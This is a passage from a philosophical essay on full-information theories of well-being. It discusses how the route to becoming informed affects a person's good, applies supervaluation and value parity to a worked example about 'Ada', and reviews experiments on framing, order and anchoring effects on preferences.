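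Some people also favour routes that would never make them fully informed. Carlsmith imagined someone with little interest in the truth who deliberately closes off inquiry and settles into a comfortable deception. A theorist who respects this preference no longer has a full-information theory, and one who overrides it is no longer using the person's actual attitudes to decide how they become informed. Most theorists would probably override it and say that the person would not want to be deceived if they knew better, but that appeals to the person's idealized attitudes, not their actual ones.

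### The route she would endorse afterwards

Letting Ada's informed self choose the route allows for the possibility that her present opinions about how to decide rest on ignorance, as her opinion of the convent may. A theory that corrects one should arguably correct the other. But someone has to inform Ada by some route before her informed self can choose one, and which route to use is the original question.

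The theorist can avoid this circle by asking which routes a person would approve of after taking them. Some routes would fail this test. If Ada learned about the convent during a month without sleep, she might decide once rested that she should never have learned about it that way.

Carlsmith objected that too many routes would pass. If a person reads his novel, she becomes an egoist and is glad she read it, but if she reads only an accurate summary, she stays an altruist and is glad she stopped there. Both routes pass, though they lead to opposite desires. Most processes that change what people want can also change what they think of the process. Carlsmith pointed out that someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also get you to describe the experience as seeing the light.

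A stricter test would accept a route only if the informed selves from every other route also approved of it. The egoist's route would fail because the altruist disapproves of it, but the altruist's route might fail for the same reason. If every informed self approves only of the route she took, no route passes. The theorist would also have to decide whose approval counts, and couldn't exclude the victims of brainwashing without already knowing which routes are brainwashing.

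The theorist could instead keep the person's actual attitudes about procedure and improve them a little. Carlsmith tried to construct such a compromise and found no good place to stop. Suppose that what is good for Ada is what ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years, and that each step they take must be one that another ten copies would endorse after thinking about it for a thousand years. If the first ten take 100 steps, checking them requires 1,000 more copies. If each of those panels also takes 100 steps, checking the panels requires another 100,000. At every level, the theorist can ask whether one more round of checking would have caught a mistake.

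Ada has to stop somewhere, and a limited process can still be good evidence of what a longer one would conclude. But here the process is supposed to be what makes something good for her, so the stopping point may matter a great deal. If the first ten copies would recommend the convent without any checking but trading after one round of it, then what is good for her depends on how many rounds the theorist chose to include.

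### Ordinary favourable conditions

Rosati offers a less demanding standard. She held that a person's good has to connect with what the person cares about. Norlin reported that, in explaining this requirement, she appealed to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her. Ada has probably met these conditions many times, and she doesn't have to live three lives to do so.

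Norlin compares theories of this general kind to the standard philosophical account of colour, on which something is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Ordinary daylight and healthy eyes seem to be enough to judge that a lemon is yellow, without checking it under every possible light. Perhaps identifying a person's good does not require extraordinary conditions either.

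Rosati developed the idea in "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996), which defends what she called two-tier internalism. Internalism about a person's good is roughly the view that nothing can be good for her unless she is capable of caring about it. The first tier concerns what she would want under some idealized conditions. The second requires her to accept the authority of those conditions when, in Sobel's summary, she is "sober and aware". If Ada, when sober and aware, would give no weight to what a chameleon-like adviser wanted for her, that adviser's preferences do not determine her good.

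This combines some advantages of the previous two options. Ada's own attitudes determine which conditions have authority, so the theorist isn't imposing them on her. But only her attitudes when she is thinking clearly count, so she can be wrong about the procedure when drunk or distraught. The regress also stops, at a state of mind Ada knows from experience. Sobel would resist the proposal, but he thought it was better than Enoch's appeal to all of a person's actual desires at ensuring that her good is not alien to her.

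A critic can still ask why a person should be free of distress. The professor's grief at the funeral may be distressing, but it may also be his best guide to what his colleagues mean to him. The available information also changes over time, so a theorist who defined a person's good by ordinary conditions would face Loeb's objection about the man whose diet is good for him only until nutritionists learn more.

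The proposal reduces the number of admissible routes but still leaves more than one. It excludes the month without sleep and anything else Ada would reject when thinking clearly. But on a quiet afternoon she might consider a year at the convent followed by a year on the trading floor just as authoritative as the same two years in reverse. She also has to take in the available information in some order and under some description, so she could trust a route on one quiet afternoon that she would reject on another. Rosati presented her requirement as a constraint on what can be good for a person, and several incompatible lives could satisfy it.

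### Desires a person could have reason to acquire

Shemmer restricts which of the informed self's desires count, but not how that self becomes informed. He begins by asking what an informed adviser could reasonably want. Suppose you are about to drink what you take to be gin, but the glass contains bitter lemonade, which you dislike. Your informed self would presumably want you not to want the drink. But losing that desire suddenly, without learning anything, would be an inexplicable break in your psychology, and it would be unreasonable for your informed self to want that for you. If your informed self instead imagines that you know everything she knows, you become identical to her, but the advice version was supposed to keep the two of you distinct.

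Shemmer's solution is that the informed self may want you to have a desire only if it would be rational for you to adopt that desire when you learn that she recommends it. Her recommendation must have a justification that you, or someone you have good reason to trust, could understand. The informed self can easily justify not drinking the lemonade, because someone could show you what is in the glass and you already want to avoid the taste.

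According to Shemmer, this excludes three kinds of advice. The informed self can't recommend vanilla merely because she tried it and liked it, since her experience caused her preference without justifying it. She also can't rely on experiences that nobody else could check. Her report that mango gives exactly the delight you once got from a certain ice cream would, if true, give you a reason to try mango, but Shemmer held that nobody could verify it even in principle. And she can't base her advice on her own preferences, which may change. Each further moment of life gives her new information, so neither her preferences nor advice based on them would ever be final.

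The remaining advice is based on the desires you have, or should have, and on publicly available information about how to satisfy them. Shemmer concluded that this version of Railton's theory gives determinate answers. His conclusion fits the earlier contrast between beliefs and desires. If new information can affect the advice only by correcting beliefs about means, as the discovery of petrol in a glass does, then people who learn the same things for certain should end up with the same beliefs, whatever order they learn them in. An informed self who became a Stoic because she happened to read Seneca first could not base her advice on her Stoicism.

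As a result, the theory rejects many judgments that people find obvious. In one of Shemmer's examples, he is in the mood for an action film and goes to see the latest Bond. The film is good of its kind, but watching it makes him wish he were watching something subtler, and he has a terrible time. His informed self knows that he would have been better off wanting to see a drama. On Shemmer's reading, though, the informed self can't reasonably recommend the change, because nothing he could have told Shemmer about the film would have justified it. A more serious example involves a man who hates gay people. His informed self spends two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, comes to respect gay people and wants to move to San Francisco. Most readers would think the actual man better off without his hatred, but he could only conclude that the island had driven his informed self mad. Shemmer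 acknowledged the conflict and wrote that we must either reject this analysis of well-being or question our intuitions.

Shemmer may have restricted the adviser more than necessary. Sobel remarked that it would be odd to refuse restaurant tips from local people because the desires we would form in response seemed alien to us. If several friends with tastes like Shemmer's had walked out of the Bond film wishing for a drama, he would have had some evidence that he would too. Shemmer would answer that evidence that he will change his mind does not justify changing it. That position is consistent, but it requires giving up Sobel's thought that pineapple could be good for someone who has never tasted it and doesn't want to.

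The restriction still leaves some questions open. The professor already wants both the intellectual company at Harvard and a garden in Los Angeles, each for its own sake. He can learn from public information how much of each he would get in either city, but not how much conversation he should give up for a garden. Shemmer said in a footnote that how a person should revise one such desire under pressure from another is "extremely complicated", and left the question for separate discussion. His version therefore makes the choice of route irrelevant when a person's ends are settled and only the means are uncertain. When the ends conflict, it still needs a way of weighing them, which the argument for determinacy does not provide.

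## What holds on every way of becoming informed: ranges and supervaluation

If nobody can say which way of informing Ada is correct, a full-information theorist can consider every admissible way. The informed Adas who result may disagree about the convent, but they all refuse the cherry pie. The theorist can count whatever they agree on as settled and accept that there is no fact about the rest. To do this consistently, she needs rules for reasoning about claims that hold on some ways of informing Ada and fail on others, such as the rules logicians have developed for vague words.

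### Truth on every way of filling in the details

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, looked for the right logic for words with borderline cases, such as "bald" and "red". He treated vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrated it with invented words. Suppose we stipulate only that a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. Then "14 is nice" is neither true nor false, because our rules don't cover 14.

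If "indefinite" is treated as a third value alongside true and false, the values of a compound sentence's parts don't always determine the value of the whole. Fine showed this with the example of a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" means the same as "the blob is pink", so it is indefinite too. But "the blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, since the two colours exclude each other. Both compounds join two indefinite sentences with "and", yet they have different values.

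Fine's alternative, supervaluation, was to consider every admissible way of making the language completely precise. We could sharpen "nice" to include or exclude 14, but we could not exclude 20, because we have already stipulated that 20 is nice. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. In Fine's words, "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". Every sharpening makes the blob either pink or red, so "the blob is pink or red" is true even though neither "the blob is pink" nor "the blob is red" is true.

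The phrase "what Ada would want if fully informed" is similarly incomplete because it doesn't specify a route, and each admissible route completes it differently. Under supervaluation, a claim about Ada's good is true if it holds on every admissible route, false if it holds on none, and neither true nor false if it holds on only some.

### Four lives on four routes

Suppose Ada could become a trader (T), a nun or sister (S), or a mother of six (M). She could also devote her life to eating as many bricks as possible (B), one of Carlsmith's examples of an aim that hardly any of his informed selves would have. Suppose there are only four admissible routes, and her informed selves rank the lives as follows.

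| Route | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | S | M | B |
| 2 | S | T | M | B |
| 3 | M | T | S | B |
| 4 | T | M | S | B |

Supervaluation then gives these results.

| Claim | Routes on which it holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B is the worst life for Ada | 1, 2, 3, 4 | True |
| T is the best | 1, 4 | Neither |
| S is the best | 2 | Neither |
| M is the best | 3 | Neither |
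| One of T, S and M is the best | 1, 2, 3, 4 | True |
| T is better than S | 1, 3, 4 | Neither |
| B is better than M | None | False |

It is true that one of trading, the convent and motherhood is best for Ada, but not true of any particular one that it is best. The claim that the blob is pink or red has the same structure. Every informed Ada ranks one of the three lives first, so the general claim holds on every route, but different informed Adas rank different lives first.

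A partial ranking leaves some pairs unranked. We can draw Ada's by placing one life above another, with a line between them, only if the first is better on all four routes.

```
T     S     M
 \    |    /
  \   |   /
   \  |  /
      B
```

The drawing leaves out some of what the four routes have in common. It gives trading, the convent and motherhood the same position, but trading comes first or second on every route, while each of the other two comes third on two of them. So it is true that trading is one of the two best lives for Ada. It is also true that if motherhood is better for her than trading, then motherhood is best of all, because she prefers motherhood to trading only on route 3, where motherhood comes first. A theorist should therefore keep the list of routes and not just the partial ranking.

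Trading beats the convent on three routes out of four, so one might think that it is three-quarters of the way to being better. But that fraction depends on how we count routes. If we divided route 2 into three, according to which nun's diary Ada read first, the score would be three all. Supervaluation avoids the problem because it asks only whether the routes are unanimous. (Voting among informed selves does require a way to count them.)

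### Unsettled, or settled that neither is better

According to supervaluation, either trading or the convent is better for Ada, but there is no fact about which. On a rival reading of the same table, the two lives are determinately unranked, meaning it is a definite fact that neither is better and that they are not equally good.

The usual support for the rival reading is the small-improvement argument. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, retells a version by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo, it seems, was the better artist. A slightly better Mozart, who lived a little longer and wrote another Requiem and a couple of operas, would still not be a better artist than Michelangelo. But if the two had been equally good, the improvement would have broken the tie, as the better office would for an indifferent professor. So they were not equally good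 either. Chang holds that such items are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

To apply the argument to Ada, suppose the trading job pays $150,000 a year, and her informed selves would prefer it to the convent if it paid more than the following amounts.

| Route | Pay above which she prefers trading |
|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 |
| 2 | $200,000 |
| 3 | $80,000 |
| 4 | $70,000 |

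A raise to $155,000 makes the trading job better on every route. But on route 2 she still prefers the convent, so the raise does not make the job better than the convent on every route. The two lives were therefore not tied. A supervaluationist accepts this but rejects the other premise, that neither life is better. On each route one of them is better, but we can't truthfully name either as the better life.

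Rabinowicz makes this reply more generally. It could be indeterminate whether Mozart and Michelangelo were equally good, determinate that the improved Mozart was better than the real one, and indeterminate whether the improved Mozart was better than Michelangelo. It could still be determinate that Mozart was better than Michelangelo, worse, or equally good. Our reluctance to call either artist better therefore fits both readings, and we can't use the small-improvement argument to decide between them.

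Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, wrote that indeterminacy had always seemed to her the least plausible explanation of hard cases, though she named a dozen philosophers who disagree. One of her reasons, from "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), is that we resolve hard cases differently from borderline ones. If we have to sort men into bald and not bald, we can toss a coin over a borderline man, and there is nothing left to argue about. If Ada tosses a coin between the convent and the trading floor, whether she chose well still seems an open question. The examples do differ in this way, but the difference may come from what is at stake rather than from the absence of vagueness. Whether a patient is still alive can also be a borderline matter, and nobody would be content to settle it with a coin.

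Rabinowicz offers a model that makes parity easy to define. He starts from the idea that one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it. There may be several permissible ways to rank the same items, and one item is better than another if it is higher in every permissible ranking. Two items are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. If we treat Ada's four rankings as the permissible ones, we get the same drawing as before, with bricks at the bottom. But "one of T, S and M is the best" is now false, because the best life would have to come above the others in every permissible ranking, and none of them does.

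A supervaluationist treats each of the four rankings as a candidate for the truth about Ada's good, whereas on Rabinowicz's model all four together make up that truth. The model can also cover routes that leave Ada without a settled attitude. She might prefer one life, prefer the other, be indifferent, or have what Rabinowicz calls a gap, in which she could make herself choose but would not have resolved the conflict. Any non-empty combination of these four attitudes might be permissible, which makes 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between two lives, of which better, worse and equally good are only three.

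For a full-information theorist, the choice between the readings depends partly on how "would" works. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, "if Ada were fully informed, she would prefer trading to the convent" is true only if she prefers trading in all the most similar possible situations in which she is informed. If she prefers trading in some of them and the convent in others, that sentence is false, and so is the sentence that she would prefer the convent. For a theorist who accepts this, the two lives are determinately unranked. Robert Stalnaker, who defended a rival account, applied supervaluation to such cases and held that neither sentence is true or false. Sidgwick and Railton wrote as though there were a single resultant desire, which fits Stalnaker's account better, but they were not addressing this dispute.

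### Broome's argument that incommensurability is vagueness

In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1999, first published 1997) asks whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive. He thinks there is no determinate answer. How impressive a building is depends on its size, its place in the landscape, the technical achievement it represents and more, and nothing fixes exactly how these weigh against one another. Many comparisons of value are like this, and philosophers call the values incommensurable. Broome asks whether the lack of an answer is vagueness or something else.

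Broome later called the two possibilities soft and hard, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. The lack of an answer is soft if it consists only of vagueness, and hard if it is definite that neither thing is better and that they are not equal. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* similarly uses "soft incomparabilism" for the view that things can be incomparable, but only through vagueness. In Ada's table, the lack of an answer is soft on the supervaluationist reading and hard on the parity reading.

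Broome's original argument used what he called the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if it is definite that *y* is not better than *x*, but not definite that *x* is not better than *y*, then *x* is definitely better than *y*. The rationale is that *x* already has the advantage, which should be enough to make it better.

Ada's case shows how the collapsing principle threatens hard incommensurability. On the parity reading, the trading job and the convent are on a par whenever the pay is between $60,000 and $200,000, because some routes favour each. But suppose route 2 includes a forty-day fast, and it is unclear whether this makes the route inadmissible. The upper limit would be $80,000 without route 2, so the limit is vague. At $150,000, the convent is definitely not better than the job, since routes 1, 3 and 4 favour the job. But it is indeterminate whether the job is better, because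 that depends on whether route 2 counts. The collapsing principle implies that the job is definitely better, which contradicts this indeterminacy. A believer in parity must therefore either accept that the range has perfectly sharp limits or reject the principle.

There are good reasons to reject the collapsing principle. Rabinowicz describes a counterexample by Erik Carlson, in which two philosophers, Alf and Beth, differ only in that Alf has rhetorical skills. These skills definitely don't make him a worse philosopher than Beth, but it is indeterminate whether they make him a better one. Elson argues in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* that the principle is either false or empty, because it leads to a contradiction if there are any borderline cases and has nothing to apply to if there are none.

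In a case of Elson's that Broome retells, Elson prefers to holiday in large countries but does not care how large they are. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination for him than France, while France may be better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is then definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle fails in some cases, but he thinks Elson's example works because it is so contrived, and that the principle may hold in more common cases.

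Full-information theories supply a less contrived example. Suppose two convents are exactly alike except that one has a library. On some admissible routes Ada comes to love books, and on the others she never cares about them. No informed Ada prefers the convent without the library, so it is definitely not better. But it is indeterminate whether the convent with the library is better, because some informed Adas are indifferent. A theorist who accepts several routes has her own reason to doubt the collapsing principle, so she can't rely on it to refute parity. (Carlson and others have pointed out that a weaker principle, which concludes only that *x* is better than *y* or equally good, avoids Elson's counterexample and still excludes hard incommensurability. The two convents satisfy it as well. Broome sees no independent reason to believe it once the stronger principle has failed.)

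Broome also argues that vagueness can explain differences of degree. If the trader's pay rises from $65,000 to $75,000, trading seems to come closer to being better than the convent, though still not definitely better. At $65,000 trading is better on route 1, and at $75,000 it is better on routes 1 and 4. The second set includes the first, so we can compare them without counting routes. Broome once proposed that, in general, one thing has a vague property to a greater degree than another if it has the property on every sharpening where the other does, and on some more. He withdrew the generalisation because many properties also come in degrees for other reasons. For example, some definitely red things are redder than others.

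Broome found it harder to explain such degrees if the incommensurability is hard, because no job in the middle zone is then better than the convent, and this is equally definite for all of them. But a believer in parity can point to the same routes and reply that as the job's pay rises, more of the permissible rankings favour it. Broome allowed that one could explain the degrees in other ways with more theory, and he regarded the argument as inconclusive. His main argument now concerns people who make several choices in a row.

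### Philosophers who accept a range

In "Internal and External Reasons" (reprinted in *Moral Luck*, 1981), the source of the example of the man who mistakes petrol for gin, Bernard Williams accepted some indeterminacy about reasons. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from what he already cares about. He counted imagination as part of deliberation and saw no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, so it can be vague what a person has reason to do. Williams did not find this embarrassing, and took it to show only that having a reason is less determinate than we might have supposed.

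Williams, however, asked whether *some* sound course of deliberation would lead a person to an action, whereas a supervaluationist asks what holds on *every* admissible route. Williams's test suits claims about reasons, since people often have reasons for incompatible things. Ada could have a reason to enter the convent and also a reason to trade. But two incompatible lives can't both be the best one for her, so the supervaluationist's test suits claims about which life is best.

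James Griffin, whose caviar example helped motivate the advice version, defended an account of well-being based on informed desires in *Well-Being* (1986). Chang lists that book among works that explain hard cases by indeterminacy. Its place on her list means that a prominent defender of informed desires did not expect them to yield a precise answer every time. It does not make Griffin a supervaluationist about routes to becoming informed, because someone can think it is indeterminate how two values weigh against each other without thinking that a person's informed selves would disagree.

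Carlsmith went further and suggested that perhaps the right response to indeterminacy, even a lot of it, is tolerance. He pointed out that some people really are bald, although it is indeterminate exactly who qualifies. Similarly, he thought it would be a mistake for him to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, because none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want to, even if they disagreed about how to weigh more exotic goods that he can't yet understand. He added that it might make sense to defer to these selves despite their differences, if each of them would create a better world, by his own lights, than he would without further reflection.

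Carlsmith requires less agreement among idealized selves than a supervaluationist does. He allowed that a few might disagree with the rest, and still saw some value in the pattern. On supervaluation, a single admissible self who favors a life of eating bricks is enough to make it untrue that this is the worst life for Ada. Carlsmith could keep his verdict by calling that self implausible or by going with the majority, but he would need a further argument for excluding that self or for letting the majority decide.

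### A criterion from economics

Economists have a similar problem with people's actual choices. A shopper might buy whichever of two plans the website marks as the default, so we can't tell from her choices which plan she prefers. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (working paper 2008, final version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel proposed a welfare criterion that keeps only the consistent part of people's choices.

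They describe a choice situation by two things, the set *X* of available options and an ancillary condition *d*. An ancillary condition, which other economists call a frame, is a feature of the situation that may affect a person's choice but that the analyst does not treat as relevant to her welfare. Examples are the time at which she chooses, the way someone presents the information, and which option carries the label "status quo". Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the options she is willing to choose in that situation. The analyst also specifies a welfare-relevant domain, which contains the situations from which he is willing to take guidance. Then

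*x P\* y* if and only if, in every situation (*X*, *d*) in the domain where both *x* and *y* are available, *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*).

The criterion ranks *x* above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when she could have *x*, whatever the frame. Bernheim and Rangel point out that any criterion that ranked more pairs would sometimes overrule choice, placing *x* above *y* even though the person had chosen *y* when *x* was available.

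The ranking never goes in a circle. If it placed *x* above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *x*, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because each would rank below another. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that the domain includes every finite set of options and that she always chooses something, which rules this out.

The ranking may still not be transitive. Francene, who pays to swap one holiday for another, chooses New York over San Francisco, San Francisco over Los Angeles, and Los Angeles over New York. Suppose she would pick New York if offered all three. Then she never chooses San Francisco when New York is available, or Los Angeles when San Francisco is available, so *P\** ranks New York above San Francisco and San Francisco above Los Angeles. But it doesn't rank New York above Los Angeles, because she chooses Los Angeles when those are the only two options.

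A full-information theorist can borrow this structure by replacing frames with routes and actual choices with the choices of informed selves. For Ada, the result is the partial ranking in the drawing. No informed Ada chooses bricks when another life is available, but for any two of the other three lives, some informed Ada chooses the first and another chooses the second. Bernheim and Rangel themselves do not try to find out what anyone would want with full information, and they avoid appealing to true preferences behind people's choices. If the man with the allergy always picks cherry pie over fruit salad, their criterion ranks the pie higher, unless the analyst excludes the man's mistaken choices.

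Requiring unanimity across frames also means that one contrary choice can undo a ranking. If a diner chooses soup over salad a thousand times and then chooses salad once from a confusing menu, the criterion no longer ranks soup above salad. Bernheim and Rangel conceded that if every conceivable situation counted, inconsistency might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". They therefore let the analyst exclude some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate the person.

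But pruning can be controversial. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person would choose *x* over *y* at the moment of consumption but *y* over *x* a day earlier. Some people trust the earlier choice because she is further from temptation, while others trust the later one because she can then appreciate the reward properly. Her choices alone can't show who is right. Bernheim and Rangel keep both choices in the domain and accept that the two options are unranked.

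### Who decides which routes count

Pruning has an equally large effect on Ada's good. If a theorist excludes route 2, trading becomes better for her than the convent. If the theorist excludes route 3 as well, trading becomes the best life of all. The theorist can also go wrong by excluding too few routes. Suppose she admits a fifth route, on which a cult trains Ada to rank bricks first, then the convent, then motherhood, then trading. No life is then better for Ada than any other, so it is no longer true even that bricks are worst. In general, adding a route can remove claims from the list of truths but can never add one, and excluding a route has the opposite effect.

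A theorist who accepts a range can still use the tests that failed to single out one correct route. Rosati's test excludes the month without sleep, and Sobel's excludes any route that misleads Ada about the lives. The theorist can then apply supervaluation to the remaining routes.

A theorist can also admit routes she is unsure about. Wrongly admitting a route may keep her from stating a truth, but wrongly excluding one may lead her to tell Ada that trading is best for her when it isn't. It seems worse to give Ada false advice about how to live than to give her none, so the theorist should usually keep a doubtful route.

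Even a theorist who is generous about which routes count must exclude some. She can exclude the cult if it lied to Ada, kept her exhausted or prevented her from considering other lives. These are faults in how Ada learned, and one can identify them without knowing what is good for her. But a theorist who excludes the cult only because it left Ada wanting to eat bricks is using her own opinion about Ada's good to choose the routes that are supposed to determine it.

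A harder case is Carlsmith's novel, which turns readers into egoists without telling them anything false. If a cautious theorist admits both the route on which Ada reads the novel and the route on which she reads only a summary, it may be indeterminate whether a life of helping strangers is good for her. That is tolerable if there are only a few such books. But if for every way of life some truthful book would win Ada over to it, and the theorist admits all of these books, then no claim about which lives are better for her is true.

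A theorist could say that this is what Ada is like, and that if the right book could persuade someone of anything, her good includes only what her routes agree on. Most people would rather conclude that some of the books are improper influences. They may be right, but they would need a reason for excluding those books that doesn't depend on what the books would lead her to want.

### When the boundary is itself vague

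The theorist may be unable to say exactly which routes are admissible. Route 2, with its forty-day fast, could be a borderline case. The claim that trading is better for Ada than the convent is neither true nor false if Route 2 is admissible, and true if it isn't. So if Route 2 is borderline, it is indeterminate whether the claim is true or neither true nor false.

Fine allowed that "admissible" might itself be vague. In that case, the theorist can apply the same treatment again, considering every reasonable way of drawing the boundary and asking what holds on all of them. For example, bricks are the worst life for Ada whether or not route 2 counts as admissible, so that verdict is secure. If "reasonable" is vague too, the theorist can repeat the process for that word.

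This problem does less damage than the regress in which panels of ten copies checked other panels' work. In that regress, one more round of checking could change Ada's best life from the convent to trading. Moving the boundary may make a true claim indeterminate, or an indeterminate one true, but it can't make a true claim false as long as at least one route falls within both the old and new boundaries. The claim would have to hold on that route to be true before the move, and fail on it to be false afterwards.

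Supervaluation also has an odd consequence for a series of a thousand books about the convent, running from a plain history to a cult's training manual, each slightly more manipulative than the one before. Every precise boundary makes some book the last admissible one, so it is true that there is a last admissible book, although it isn't true of any particular book that it is the last. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, and supervaluation has several rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Fine himself challenged the logical possibility of borderline cases in 2020.

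A full-information theorist need not rely entirely on supervaluationism. Rabinowicz called it controversial, used it because it is simple, and doubted that his main conclusions depended on it. On both supervaluation and Rabinowicz's model of parity, one life is better for Ada than another if she would prefer it on every admissible route. The two differ on what follows when different routes lead her to conflicting preferences. How often that happens depends on how much the order or wording of accurate information can change people's preferences, and on whether the effect lasts once they know a great deal.

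## Whether order and framing effects fade with knowledge and reflection

Many experiments have shown that order and wording can change what people choose. For a defender of full-information theories, it matters more whether these effects shrink as people learn, practise and reflect, and whether they would eventually disappear.

### One epidemic, two descriptions

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One health programme would save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 people read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths: under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was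 a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this second group chose the certain programme.

Each person read only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But the two percentages differ by 50 points, so if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these people would have chosen differently if they had read the other version instead. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and again found a clear effect of wording, about half as large as in the original.

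Tversky and Kahneman compared the effect of wording on preferences to the effect of perspective on how things look. One mountain can look taller than another from one valley and shorter from the next. Like Enoch's example of the watches, this comparison fits the view that some things are good regardless of what anyone desires, since a mountain's height does not depend on where anyone stands.

### Evidence that arrives one piece at a time

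Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, from *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), describes how order could affect someone who judges evidence piece by piece. Let *S*ₖ be how strongly she believes a claim after *k* pieces, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*].

Here *s*(*x*ₖ) is how favourable she judges the newest piece of evidence to be, *R* is the reference point she compares it with, and *w*ₖ is the weight she gives that evidence. When she asks only whether each piece counts for or against the claim, *R* is 0 and *s*(*x*ₖ) runs from −1 to 1. Favourable evidence gets a weight proportional to 1 − *S*ₖ₋₁, the gap between her previous confidence and certainty. Unfavourable evidence gets a weight proportional to *S*ₖ₋₁, so it has more effect the more confident she was.

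The invented rule for Brandt's professor was a special case of this model. If a favourable item closes a fraction *p* of the distance to 1 and an unfavourable one closes a fraction *n* of the distance to 0, the order again makes a difference of *p* × *n*, and the later item has more influence. Psychologists call this recency. When earlier items have more influence, they call it primacy.

If both items are favourable and close fractions *p* and *q* of the remaining distance to 1, they leave (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) of the original distance in either order. The model therefore predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) derived this prediction for auditors, who check a company's accounts one piece of evidence at a time.

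*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reported experiments that fit the model. People showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and the effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the formula *p* × *n* implies. The recency remained even after training meant to help them understand the task.

The model predicts primacy in other conditions. Someone who waits until the end of a short, simple series to judge it starts from her view of the first item and adjusts for the rest. In a long series, Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to become less sensitive to each new item, so early ones would count for more. The case for convergence depends on how quickly sensitivity declines, which the model doesn't specify.

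These experiments are about beliefs, so they are only indirect evidence about desires. People have a standard for correcting their beliefs, and someone who knows that order is irrelevant can try to ignore it. If order still affects what they believe, it would be surprising if it never affected what they want.

### Prices from arbitrary numbers

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argued in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that even people who have already experienced something can value it differently depending on an unrelated number.

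Researchers showed 55 business students items such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. Those whose last two digits were in the top fifth would pay about $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. For every product, the correlation between the digits and the most a student would pay was between 0.32 and 0.52.

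Their next experiment comes closer to testing informed desires. They played an unpleasant high-pitched noise to 132 people, most of them students at MIT. They asked some whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and mentioned no price to the rest. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, over nine rounds. The average was about 60 cents for people who had considered 50 cents, 40 cents for those who had considered 10, and 44 cents for those who had seen no price. In every round a computer checked each answer by asking about slightly higher and lower payments, and it asked the person to reconsider if the replies were inconsistent. Ariely and colleagues concluded that experience with the noise did not make the effect fade.

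Some preferences were stable. More than 95% of the business students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, whatever their social security numbers. But the number did change how people ranked things of different kinds, not only the prices they named. Someone who would accept 45 cents to hear the noise prefers the noise plus 45 cents to silence, while someone who demands 60 cents prefers silence to that same combination. The professor is also comparing different kinds of things when he weighs conversation against a garden.

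*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, argues that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it. In one study, the researchers asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would come if he paid them. The students who had considered paying were later more willing than the others to come for free.

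Replications of the pricing experiments have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found no effect. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, found a weaker effect than the original and recommended caution about first findings in general. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. The last two could both be right, since an experiment can produce a much lower estimate than the original and still be too imprecise to contradict it.

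The largest of these replications is in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020). In Amsterdam, 316 people each rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price, so they could see that it was random. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, then stated the lowest price they would accept. Ioannidis and colleagues also collected earlier experiments that used real payments. Each ratio below is the average valuation among people who had seen a high number divided by the average among people who had seen a low one.

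| Experiment | What people valued | Subjects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | Ordinary products | 55 | 1.71 |
| Ariely and colleagues | Unpleasant experiences | 61 on average, over four results | 2.16 |
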